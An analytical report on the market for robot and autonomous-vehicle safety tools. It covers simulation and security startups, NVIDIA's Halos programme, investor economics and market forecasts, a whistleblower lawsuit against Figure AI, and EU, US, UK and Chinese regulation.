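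Antioch sells a broader kind of simulation and needs no certificate to sell it. The company, founded in New York in May 2025, lets engineers build a virtual copy of their robot and test its software in the cloud. Many companies now test real robots in physical spaces instead. Co-founder Harry Mellsop, who used to work at Tesla, said that some had spent millions of dollars on mock warehouses and others had rented Airbnb homes to test household robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Antioch lands $4.25M in preseed funding to accelerate autonomous robot testing* (2025).

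Antioch first simulates the physical tests each customer already runs, so that engineers can check the simulated results against known ones. It then adds situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a warehouse fire. In *Antioch raises funding to bring ‘software speed’ to robot development*, Hernández Dalas gives Mellsop's example of an engineer who wants to replace a robot's mapping program. An AI assistant swaps in the new program, runs 1,000 scenarios and reports which results improved and which got worse.

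Antioch can simulate cameras, lidar and radar, but in April 2026 it was still working on soft objects, liquids and fine handling. Its tests are therefore better suited to a warehouse vehicle that has to detect pedestrians than to a home robot that pours hot water. Matching the customer's earlier tests doesn't prove that the simulator is right about a fire, because nobody has staged one to compare it with.

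Antioch began serving large customers in November 2025, six months after it was founded, and says they include several of the biggest American technology companies. In April 2026, when it had eight employees, it announced another $8.5 million in funding. The earlier list of safety-tool rounds omits this funding. Including it raises the 2026 narrow count from $13 million to $21.5 million. That is 0.04 percent of F-Prime's total, still less than half the 2025 share.

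Foretellix, an Israeli company, applies a method from chip design to self-driving vehicles. An engineer describes a general situation, such as a car cutting in front of a truck, and the software generates many versions with different speeds, gaps and road shapes. It then records which combinations the tests have covered. A developer can use this record in a safety case, where it has to show that its tests did not miss an important group of situations. Volvo's self-driving truck business began working with Foretellix in 2021.

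Applied Intuition started in 2017 with a similar market and has grown far larger than any other company described here, reaching a valuation of $15 billion in 2025. It grew partly by expanding beyond testing, and in 2023 it bought what was left of the self-driving truck company Embark. Its history shows that a simulation company can satisfy venture investors, though its safety testing business alone might not have been enough.

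### Security inside the device

Exein puts its security software inside a device's firmware, the basic program that runs the hardware. The software monitors the device as it runs and responds when a program behaves abnormally. Exein released its first product in 2023 for connected devices in general. Robots are now one of its many markets, along with energy, healthcare, cars, aircraft and factory equipment.

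Exein gives chip makers a free licence to include its software and charges those who want to use it. About 10 percent become paying users, its chief executive told Lunden (2025), in *Exein, the embedded security startup, nabs €100M at ~€700M valuation*. Exein said in 2025 that more than 1.5 billion devices carried the software. If the 10 percent refers to devices, about 150 million were paying, and charging €0.10 a year for each would bring in €15 million a year. Exein hasn't published its price, so this only illustrates how a low price can support a large business when the software ships with the chip. A maker of emergency stops can't use the same model, because each customer needs a physical device.

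Exein says it works with companies including NVIDIA, Arm, Intel and MediaTek. It claimed a fivefold rise in revenue in 2025, and its valuation doubled in four months to nearly €700 million. These figures do not show how much of its revenue comes from robots.

Claroty, whose researchers found the flaw in Universal Robots' software, protects factory networks by monitoring traffic between robot controllers and business computers and blocking unauthorised commands. *Cleared for Deployment* (Venture Forward Capital, 2026), a venture fund's survey of companies that help put robots to work, reports that Claroty raised $150 million in January 2026. Counting that round as safety-related would raise the broad total for 2026 from $283 million to $433 million, before adding Antioch. Alias Robotics makes something closer to a robot-safety product, software inside the robot that tries to stop attackers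 from taking over its joints, but its market is much narrower.

### Why some grew and others stalled

| Company | Machine-safety certificate | Main markets | Benefit besides safety | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Yes | Industrial robot arms | Fewer and shorter stops | Sold assets for $8.7 million, 2024 |
| FORT | Yes | At least nine industries | Remote control of machines | Agreed listing, 2026 |
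| Algorized | None announced | Factories and warehouses | Fewer stops | Series A and first deployments, 2026 |
| Safetics | Not needed to sell; its results support certification | Collaborative arms, mainly in South Korea | Cheaper tests, faster robots | Small Series A, 2024 |
| Antioch | Not needed to sell | Robot and vehicle developers | Faster development | Second round, 2026 |
| Foretellix | Not needed to sell | Self-driving vehicles | Faster test planning | Working with truck developers |
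| Applied Intuition | Not needed to sell test software | Cars, trucks, defence | Faster development | Valued at $15 billion, 2025 |
| Exein | Not needed for security software | Connected devices of all kinds | Protects data and uptime | Valued at $1.7 billion, 2026 |

All of these companies can claim some benefit beyond fewer injuries, so the lack of one can't explain why Veo failed. Veo's FreeMove affected output more directly than an emergency stop does, since an emergency stop mostly lets owners use a machine where they otherwise wouldn't risk it. The prospect of higher output probably helps a safety company get a meeting with a factory manager, but the manager still has to rebuild a work area to use the product.

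The companies with the highest valuations, FORT, Applied Intuition and Exein, sell to several industries, which spreads the fixed cost of certification over more units. A $2 million certification would add $10,000 to the cost of each unit if a company sold 200 robot cells, but $100 if it sold 20,000 controllers. FORT can sell the same certified controller to a maker of farm machines and a maker of warehouse robots, though each maker still has to show that its complete machine is safe. Selling to several industries also helps protect a company from a bad year in one of them, such as the one logistics robots had in 2025.

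Sales also came faster where the customer could try the product without changing a working factory. Antioch signed up large customers within months. FORT first sold Agility a component, and the relationship later grew. The average time from first meeting to signed contract is not public for any of these companies, so the difference in speed is only a rough inference from founding dates and announcements.

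A comparison like this can easily mislead because it leaves out startups that disappeared quietly. Veo's sale price became public because Symbotic, a listed company, disclosed it. If Veo had dismissed its staff and let its patents lapse, it might have left only old funding announcements that made it look successful. Several companies may have sold a broad range of safety products and failed, in which case breadth would look much less valuable.

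Companies also supply most of the figures, usually when they are raising money. FORT claimed 27 patents in June 2026 and 25 in August. Expired patents or a different way of counting may explain the fall, which matters little to the business, but the customer and unit numbers come from the same kind of announcement. None of these companies publishes a controlled comparison showing how many injuries its products prevented. A rise in FORT's sales shows that customers want the product, but it is weaker evidence that fewer people get hurt.

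### NVIDIA's Halos programme

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, now offers robot makers much of what the safety startups sell. In June 2026 it announced Halos for Robotics, which extends a safety system it had built for self-driving vehicles (NVIDIA, 2026). Halos for Robotics bundles a computer, an operating system, safety software and an inspection laboratory.

The computer, IGX Thor, runs the AI that interprets camera images. It also contains a separate safety processor, with its own power and clock, which NVIDIA designed to keep working when the main processor fails so that it can put the robot into a safe state. Other circuits check the chip for hardware faults. The operating system can keep safety functions apart from ordinary programs, and a sensor connection checks that data arrive intact.

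These checks catch faults in the hardware and the data but not mistakes by the neural network, so a robot maker still has to supply evidence that its network will recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet.

NVIDIA also provides the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, software that uses cameras on the building as well as sensors on the robot. The cameras can see a worker coming round a corner before the robot can. The software tracks people and vehicles, tells the robot to slow down or stop, and returns to a safe mode if poor light or a blocked lens makes the picture unreliable (Nakamura, 2026, *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ*). The blueprint is open source, so other companies can adapt it, and NVIDIA earns money when they run it on NVIDIA computers.

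The inspection laboratory checks whether a product built with Halos meets the requirements for functional safety, AI and cybersecurity. ANAB, an American accreditation board, has examined the laboratory's competence and impartiality and accredited it. Bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions issue the final certificate, and they recognise the laboratory's work as part of their own process. A robot maker can therefore find problems earlier, but it still needs an outside certificate.

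At launch the laboratory had 43 members, of which 23 worked on robots, 16 on vehicles and four on both. Membership doesn't mean a company's product has passed inspection. The robot version of Halos was available only to early users, and TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the main components for readiness.

Agility was the first robot maker to adopt parts of Halos. It is building the IGX Thor computer and the operating system into its own system for detecting people near Digit, its humanoid. Digit's safety technology comes from more than one supplier. FORT provides the robot's handheld emergency stop and communications, and the two companies are developing a link to safety systems elsewhere in the building. *Agility and FORT Robotics Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a memorandum of understanding, which is usually weaker than a purchase contract. Agility's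 own engineers are designing how the robot moves safely.

Halos could take business from independent firms in two ways. It gives robot makers free software for detecting people, which is close to what Veo sold and Algorized sells. It also helps established equipment makers build safety functions themselves. KION, a large maker of forklifts and warehouse equipment, is using the blueprint to develop its own safety software. NVIDIA's investment would also be hard for a startup to match. The company claims more than 18,600 engineer-years of work on vehicle safety, though most of that work would be irrelevant to an emergency stop.

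Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interprets the Halos programme as NVIDIA's attempt to control how robots reach the market. NVIDIA also has influence over the rules, since by its own account it is the convenor for IEC 61508, the standard that many of these products must meet. But it doesn't control the certification bodies, and a robot maker can still get a certificate without using Halos.

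FORT's experience shows how Halos could bring independent firms customers instead. FORT joined the programme on launch day and used the blueprint to build a product that combines a building's cameras with its own controls, so it did not have to develop the camera software from scratch. NVIDIA also gave FORT a place in its exhibition at the industry's main American trade show. FORT had already agreed in March to add safety functions to a computer made by Advantech and powered by IGX Thor. Each sale of that computer gives FORT a chance to sell its controls.

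There is little evidence yet of extra sales. FORT had over 600 customers and 19,000 units when Halos launched, and two months later reported over 600 customers and 19,500 units. Its new product was "safety-certifiable" at launch, which means only that it should be able to pass certification. The arrangement also depends on NVIDIA leaving the remaining work to partners. If NVIDIA later adds its own wireless stop and remote control, FORT would compete with its own software supplier.

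### Robot makers and established suppliers

Robot makers have their own reasons to bundle software with their robots. Boston Dynamics sells software for managing its robots, and Agility runs its own system for Digit. A maker already knows its robot's position, speed and braking distance, which an outside supplier has to obtain through a connection. It can also spread the cost of the software over every robot and save the customer from dealing with another company. Venture Forward Capital calls bundling the biggest threat to the independent firms it surveyed.

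Independent firms can sell to factories that use robots from several makers, because one maker's software may not control another's robots. At the Automate trade show in June 2026, the fleet-software company InOrbit ran machines from eight manufacturers on one model factory floor. Its software assigns jobs and manages traffic, and also uses NVIDIA's Halos. Fleet software is a safety tool only where it prevents collisions or stops machines near people, but it shows why a customer might pay an outside company for a function that each robot already has.

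Venture Forward Capital also argues that robot makers cannot quickly copy specialist advantages such as accreditation. But its main example of accreditation is the laboratory of NVIDIA, a platform company that bundles safety. This suggests that a large enough company can gain such an advantage for its own products, even if a small robot maker can't. Venture Forward Capital is also a venture fund that invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the idea that there will be room for independent companies.

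Independent firms also compete with established suppliers such as SICK and Siemens, whose certified devices a factory may already use. Startups have to do something those devices can't, such as recognising a person behind an obstacle or stopping a robot that isn't wired to the factory.

Suppliers can also gain from the new systems. NVIDIA's programme relies on safety microcontrollers from Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments, and on QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products. Nakamura sees a similar opportunity for Japanese companies, which could sell the parts, installation and safety knowledge needed to use foreign robots and AI in Japanese factories. TÜV Rheinland has worked for competing suppliers, certifying FreeMove for Veo and inspecting Halos for NVIDIA. Testing bodies can charge whether a startup, a robot maker or a chip company supplies the safety system, while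 Veo's investors had put their money into one supplier.

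## What investors say and how they size the market

A startup that charges a hypothetical $2,000 a year per robot for a safety product would earn $10 million a year if 5,000 humanoids used it. To earn $100 million, it would need 50,000 humanoids, nearly four times the number that manufacturers shipped in 2025. Even at a much higher price, today's humanoids would be a small market. Investors who still back safety startups usually argue that the product does more than prevent injuries, or that robots won't spread without it.

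### What an investor has to estimate

The number of possible buyers matters so much because venture returns come from a few very large successes. The table extends the earlier example by valuing the startup at ten times its annual sales, which is generous for a company that sells equipment. The last column shows what the seed investor's 8.2 percent holding would be worth. That investor has a $100 million fund, whose backers hope to get back $300 million.

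| Machines paying $2,000 a year | Annual sales | Company value | 8.2 percent holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $8.2 million |
| 50,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $82 million |
| 200,000 | $400 million | $4 billion | $328 million |

Only the last row satisfies the fund. If the startup won a quarter of its market, that market would need 800,000 machines.

Counting only humanoids understates the market. Universal Robots alone has shipped more than 100,000 collaborative arms, according to Venture Forward Capital, and 200,000 machines would be about 4 percent of the industrial robots in operation worldwide. But many of those robots work behind fences, which don't bring in annual fees.

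How much a safety company can charge depends partly on the robot's price. A $2,000 annual fee is 4 percent of the price of a $50,000 humanoid but 0.4 percent of a $500,000 one, so cheaper robots leave less room for the fee. Revenue also depends on whether customers pay every year. If they pay only once, 50,000 machines bring in $100 million, but adding 10,000 machines the next year brings in only $20 million.

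A safety product also needs a buyer with a budget. A robot maker can put a safety controller into every unit it builds, so one sale covers thousands of machines, but a customer that large can force the price down and may later build its own. A factory's safety manager buys for one site and tends to judge a purchase by the accidents it prevents. The operations manager judges it by output and often has more to spend.

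Certification costs money before the product earns any. A team that spends $3 million a year and needs two years to get its certificate will spend $6 million before its first certified sale. A startup with the median seed value of $16.0 million would have to sell about 27 percent of itself to raise that, and the fund would have used two of its ten years. Once issued, the certificate protects the startup from rivals, which have to go through the same process.

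The likely acquirers are robot makers, chip makers and established suppliers such as SICK. All of them could build the product themselves, so they have little reason to pay much more than the cost of building it, plus something for the time saved and any customers the startup has signed.

In *Physical Autonomy (Part I)*, the venture firm GC1 Ventures also says it wants robot companies whose products improve with every deployment and that can grow from renting out robots into running data platforms. It is less interested in robots that capture no mission-critical data. A wireless stop button would do badly on this test because it records little except when somebody pressed it. A system that tracks people around a robot could log every near miss and learn from the log. But a safety product that improved with every deployment, as GC1 wants, might need a new certificate each time it changed.

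### Insurance policy or growth asset

Run Ventures led the $13 million round for Algorized, whose software detects people near machines by radio. "Most safety tech is an insurance policy; Algorized is a growth asset," said PT Ungvichian, a partner at the firm, in the startup's announcement. Ungvichian argues that robots able to work at full speed around people would unlock billions of dollars in unused capacity.

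Invented figures can illustrate why an investor would rather own the growth asset. Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year near people and injures someone twice in every million hours, at $100,000 an injury, for an expected cost of $400 a year. A tool that prevented half the injuries would save $200 a year, a tenth of the $2,000 fee. If the tool also cut the robot's stoppages from an hour to ten minutes a shift, as in the earlier example of a fenced cell, the factory would gain about 208 hours over 250 shifts, worth about $10,400 at $50 an hour of robot time.

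The gain shrinks quickly if people seldom interrupt the robot. With three interruptions a shift instead of 30, the extra output is worth about $1,040, and the tool no longer pays for itself even with the injury savings. The $200 in injury savings may also be far too low for some customers, because it covers only the average cost of an injury. Cruise lost its permits after one accident, and a company facing that risk might pay a great deal for insurance against it.

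The same method gives a rough check on Ungvichian's "billions." At $10,400 a robot, reaching $2 billion a year would take about 192,000 robots, or 4 percent of the world's industrial robots, each interrupted as often as the one in the example. That is possible, but Algorized's announcement gives no figures for stops avoided at any site and mentions "signed demand" without an amount.

The Amazon Industrial Innovation Fund has also invested in Algorized. Amazon runs robots in its warehouses and could use the product, so its investment is somewhat better evidence of demand than Run Ventures' praise. But a company of Amazon's size can afford a small stake in a technology it never adopts.

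### The claim that safety decides deployment

Venture Forward Capital argues that a robot that works in a laboratory still needs a business willing to deploy it, an insurer willing to cover it and a regulator willing to permit it. The fund therefore expects companies that sell certification, cybersecurity and insurance to determine which robots go into use. It compares them with the companies that sold monitoring, identity checks and security for cloud computing, and says large firms would not move their budgets to the cloud without them.

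The comparison with cloud security is weaker for humanoids than for industrial arms. Cloud security companies could sell to many businesses that already paid for computing. Venture Forward Capital itself estimates that working humanoids number in the low thousands worldwide, and says this support business becomes highly profitable only when many machines generate incidents, updates and compliance work. It considers the small number of machines a threat, though a lesser one than bundling.

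These claims imply that robots need safety products before they can spread, so a safety startup has to build its product before there are enough robots for it to make money. A startup that spends $5 million a year and charges $2,000 a machine has to sell its product for 2,500 machines to cover its costs, which could be most of the humanoids now working. Until it does, its investors have to cover its losses.

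Cybersecurity companies are less exposed to this problem because they can sell protection for machines that factories already have. Venture Forward Capital reports that manufacturers take 180 days on average to fix a software flaw, about six times as long as ordinary IT departments. That gives attackers about five more months to exploit the flaw, so a product that blocks attacks in the meantime is useful whether or not humanoids ever sell.

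Majlis Advisory, which led a seed round for Deepen AI, makes a similar case for data. Deepen AI aligns, labels and checks the camera and lidar recordings that developers use to train self-driving vehicles and robots. If the two sensors are slightly misaligned, the software places a pedestrian in the wrong spot, and the network learns the error. The vehicle may then brake for obstacles that aren't there or notice a real one too late. Majlis co-founder Siddik Bakir calls this work "infrastructure, not tooling", meaning that customers can't do without it and so will keep paying for it. Deepen AI's product is safety-related rather than solely for safety, since developers also use such data to make their machines more capable. The company's announcement gives no amount for the round.

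Investors may also want a robotics company to have a safety plan without wanting to invest in a safety company. According to Venture Forward Capital, a PitchBook report from early 2026 found that investors now expect a robotics company to show how its product will get from the laboratory into use. The fund takes this as support for certification, security and insurance startups. But a robot maker can satisfy its investors by hiring safety engineers or buying a certified controller from Siemens, and neither requires a new startup.

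In an October 2026 note on suppliers of robot-learning data and tools, PitchBook assesses where "durable commercial opportunities" lie. Durability is a problem for safety tools too, because a chip company or robot maker can start bundling the same function with its own products.

### The doubts

The investors and advisers interviewed in ION Analytics' *Physical AI draws record capital as investors look beyond software* (2026) like physical AI because it brings large productivity gains and customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Tosh Kojima of DC Advisory, an investment bank, says investors once saw hardware as a risk and now see it as protection against competitors. By that reasoning, a certified safety controller should appeal to investors, because a manufacturer that replaces one may have to show again that its machine is safe.

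Safety does not come up as an opportunity, though. Some investors told ION Analytics that no company controls every part of a robot, which leaves room for specialists in data collection, onboard computing, autonomy software and human-robot interaction. Others saw this fragmentation as a danger because the parts are hard to combine, customers take a long time to deploy robots, and failures are expensive. ION Analytics lists three robotics ventures that closed: Cartwheel Robotics in 2026, K-Scale Labs in 2025 and Alphabet's Everyday Robots in 2023. When a robot maker closes, its safety supplier loses a customer even if the safety product worked.

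A safety supplier could also suffer if one robot maker dominates the market. Emma Norchet, who leads private technology investing at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, expects Tesla to become the dominant maker of humanoids. If she is right, a startup selling safety systems to humanoid makers would depend on one very large customer that has the engineers to build its own.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, doubts that a market for humanoid robots will ever develop. In a September 2025 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he argued that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. If he is right, startups that sell only to humanoid makers will have few customers, while those that also sell to makers of robotic arms, trucks and mobile robots will lose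 little.

### Forecasts of the market

Forecasts for humanoids from robot makers and banks differ enormously and count different things. The last column of the table multiplies each number of machines by the hypothetical $2,000 fee.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Machines | Forecast revenue | Safety sales at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | Its own robots in use by 2029 | Over 200,000 | $9 billion | $400 million |
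| Figure AI | Its own robots shipped in about four years from 2025 | Over 100,000 | – | $200 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | Humanoids sold worldwide in 2035 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Humanoids in use worldwide in 2050; revenue includes parts and repair | Over 1 billion | $5 trillion | $2 trillion |

Figure's two targets, for roughly the same date, differ by a factor of two. Goldman Sachs raised its market estimate more than sixfold in one revision, from $6 billion. Sales would have to grow about 38 percent a year for 15 years to get from Goldman's estimate for 2035 to Morgan Stanley's for 2050.

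The $2,000 fee would be too high at the scale in the bottom right-hand figure, where it would take up 40 percent of what Morgan Stanley expects customers to spend. Goldman Sachs's numbers imply a price of about $27,000 a robot, so the fee would be 7 percent of the price each year. If humanoids become that common, safety functions will probably have to be cheap software or part of the robot's price, so sellers of safety tools would gain less from the growth in robots than a $2,000 fee implies.

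All the forecasters benefit from high numbers. Figure raises money on its prospects, and banks earn fees when robot companies list on the stock market. None of the four forecasts includes a figure for safety tools, so investors have to assume a percentage. If robot buyers spent 1 percent of Goldman Sachs's $38 billion on safety tools from independent companies, the market would be $380 million a year, and at 5 percent it would be $1.9 billion. Those percentages are guesses, but which one is closer determines whether the market has room for one large company or several.

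An analyst measuring the market directly would have to decide what to include. *Agents Get Physical* (2026), a panel from the market-research firm IDC, maps the products that make up physical AI and puts security and safety in their own layer. One of that layer's three parts covers AI safety and runtime protection, which is close to the definition of safety tools used here. The other two cover the security of industrial systems and of remote access. Simulation is in a different layer.

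A forecast for IDC's safety layer would therefore include Claroty, valued at $3 billion, and probably leave out Antioch's simulated tests. Bessemer Venture Partners' *50 startups transforming industries with physical AI* puts simulation in "robotics infrastructure", together with Foxglove, whose software shows engineers what a robot is sensing and doing. A market total for that category would count everyday development tools along with safety testing.

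### The safety plan shown to Figure AI's investors

A lawsuit against Figure AI gives a rare account of investors looking at a safety plan before they invested. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure denies his claims, and no court has tested his account.

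Gruendel joined the company in October 2024 after working on safety at Amazon. He says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved his plan for improvements. Early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes, and Gruendel wrote another plan for that.

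Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure then asked Gruendel to prepare a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors. The investors liked the plan, according to the complaint as reported by Gizmodo. Gruendel says he warned the executives not to weaken it afterwards, that Edelberg cut it back heavily once the company had the money, and that he told the executives the change could look fraudulent.

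ION Analytics dates Figure's round of more than $1 billion, at a $39 billion valuation, to September 2025. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September, so the order of the two events is not quite clear. The round may have closed some weeks before the company announced it, which is common.

The complaint also describes pressure in the other direction. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) reports its allegations that executives blocked several measures to reduce risk because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors, and that someone removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. Gruendel also pushed for a certified emergency stop to protect employees near the robots, and says the company cooperated at first, then dropped the effort. One malfunctioning robot had punched a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. Several startups and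 established suppliers sell emergency stops, so the company could probably have bought one.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will show his allegations to be false. He had received a raise and a favourable review a few weeks earlier, which supports his account. Figure may point to a public June 2025 post in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach", although he was writing about its battery.

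Gruendel's legal claims concern his dismissal. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's analysis, explains that he relies on two sections of California's Labor Code and on a general rule against firing people for upholding public policy. Under one section, courts presume retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer shows otherwise. A jury could therefore decide the case without deciding whether Figure misled its investors. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote, and there appear to be no public reports of a ruling or settlement since.

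If the allegations are true, the plan helped Figure raise money, but some of the measures needed to make its robots safer would have made that harder. An investor who sees only a presentation and a demonstration can't easily tell whether the company will keep to its plan. Investors could find out by paying in stages and releasing later payments only after an outside body had checked the emergency stop. That would also give assurance companies more work.

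### Statements and money

Investors emphasize safety more than they fund it. Venture Forward Capital says that safety and security decide which robots reach the market, but notes that most of 2026's money is going to robots and the models that run them. This fits the deal records, in which known rounds for safety tools make up less than 0.1% of the 2025 total. Investors could consider safety decisive and still put little money into it if they expect NVIDIA, robot makers or established suppliers to provide the safety functions.

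The people who praise safety startups have invested in them or in similar companies. Ungvichian and Bakir were quoted in announcements by companies their firms had just backed. Such announcements are meant to attract customers and later investors, who would raise the value of the firms' shares. Venture Forward Capital invests in AI companies, so it has a similar interest. None of the three cites a survey of robot buyers, which would test demand more directly.

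Investors who turn down a safety startup seldom publish their reasons, so public comments tend to be favourable. Decisions to invest again are more informative than quotations, because existing investors have usually seen the company's accounts. Algorized says that earlier backers took part again in its 2026 round, but not how much they invested.

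## Laws, standards and insurance contracts

The main laws on robots and self-driving vehicles make the manufacturer responsible for a safe machine and mostly let it choose between building the safety functions and buying them. None of them requires it to buy a safety product from an independent company. The clearest new duty to pay an outsider comes from the EU's Machinery Regulation, which from 20 January 2027 requires manufacturers to pay a testing body to examine some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

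### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids, but not cars, trucks or military machines, and it leaves most drones to aviation law. Software sold separately to perform a safety function counts as a safety component, so a startup that sells only such software has much the same duties as the maker of a light curtain.

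The amount of outside checking depends on the product. A notified body is a testing organisation that an EU government has authorised to examine products. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

| Product | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Most robot arms; emergency stop buttons | The manufacturer alone |
| Devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body too |
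| Safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

A robot can therefore use a neural network to choose its movements and still avoid the last row, as long as something else keeps people safe. On the Siemens team's humanoid, a certified light curtain did this. The regulation gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function, which helps sellers of conventional certified devices, both startups such as FORT and established suppliers such as SICK.

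The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a certification firm, warns that the term may cover much more than engineers assume. A narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after sale, while a broad one also covers networks trained once and then frozen, which would include most camera software that recognises people. A startup selling a frozen detector might be able to check its own product under the narrow reading but would always need a notified body under the broad one. Cristal Standards has a financial interest in the broad reading, because certifiers earn more under it.

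The requirement for an outside examination may not be permanent either. The European Commission can move a product category to the middle row of the table, and its reasons for strict treatment include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain methods of assessing risk. The case for a compulsory examination weakens once good standards exist, so startups that help companies prepare for it depend partly on those standards being slow to arrive.

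Other requirements could create demand for software. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. Records of new safety software versions must be kept for five years. Machines must also withstand foreseeable attacks, and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.

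van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-tool vendor Solid Sands, argues that manufacturers will have to show that their programming tools are reliable as well as their programs. A compiler, which turns written code into machine instructions, can introduce an error that the programmer never sees. Solid Sands would benefit if manufacturers agreed. Some of these duties suit independent products, such as firmware security or a runtime monitor that keeps a robot inside its permitted space, but a large robot maker can write a data recorder itself.

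Demand will probably build gradually, because dealers can keep selling machines that lawfully reached the market before 20 January 2027, and certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire.

### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law that postponed those duties, with effect from 27 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

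The same law made a larger change for robots by taking machinery off the list of products to which most of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

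The Machinery Regulation's start date did not change, so for about 18 months notified bodies will examine learned safety functions under its general requirements, before the detailed AI requirements apply. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those standards are late, which the postponement law gives as a reason for the delay. Testing bodies lose the second assessment, and startups that sell AI Act paperwork to robot makers will wait longer for customers.

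### American rules for self-driving vehicles

American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. A company whose vehicle lacks required equipment can apply for a two-year exemption, and Amazon's Zoox obtained one in 2026. Techdirt reports that NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab into use without going through the exemption process. Applying for an exemption creates work for lawyers and the company's own engineers.

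NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers while planning new ones for software. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison describes tests of "behavioral competencies", which he wants to complete before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless vehicles. A later proposal, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, would drop the requirement for manual turn signals and set specifications for optional cyan lamps that mark a vehicle as driverless.

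Morrison wants objective tests that let a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle passes. Such tests would help companies such as Foretellix if they covered many variations of a situation, because developers would need to rehearse them in simulation. A short list of manoeuvres on a test track would create much less work, and developers could do it themselves.

Congress has considered a different approach in the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced on 5 February 2026, which would require a safety case for each automated driving system and set up a national crash-data repository (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to the draft because companies would not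 have to routinely submit their safety cases to the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. A company has less reason to pay for outside evidence if no outsider has to read its safety case.

The committee also passed a wider vehicle-safety bill, which Consumer Reports (2026) expects to become part of the transport law that Congress passes every five years. A separate House proposal covers driverless trucks. Both were still proposals in June 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that one agency regulates how trucks operate and NHTSA regulates how manufacturers design them, so a supplier of truck safety systems may have to follow both sets of rules.

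State and city rules divide the market further. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes a bill that would allow up to 800 robotaxis in Washington. A company selling a tool to operators for $2,000 a year per vehicle could earn at most $1.6 million a year there.

### British rules for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a more centralised approach, in which the government will authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat will not be liable for offences such as speeding while the vehicle is driving itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to start the first commercial pilots in spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

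A developer that needs government approval cannot avoid an outside check, but it still has to produce the evidence. Test software from an independent company could help, but public officials make the final decision.

### China's rules for humanoids

China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and officials expect over 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The full-year figure would be more than seven times Omdia's estimate of worldwide shipments in 2025, though some of the robots produced may not have reached customers. A Chinese safety requirement would therefore affect more humanoids than any other country's.

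In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. The standards would cover testing, safety governance and the grading of robots' abilities, and more than 200 companies would apply them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Testing laboratories stand to gain first, because someone would have to grade the robots.

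The science ministry followed on 30 November with ethics guidelines for robot research. Under these, developers should give people a way to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A robot maker could do this with its own stop button.

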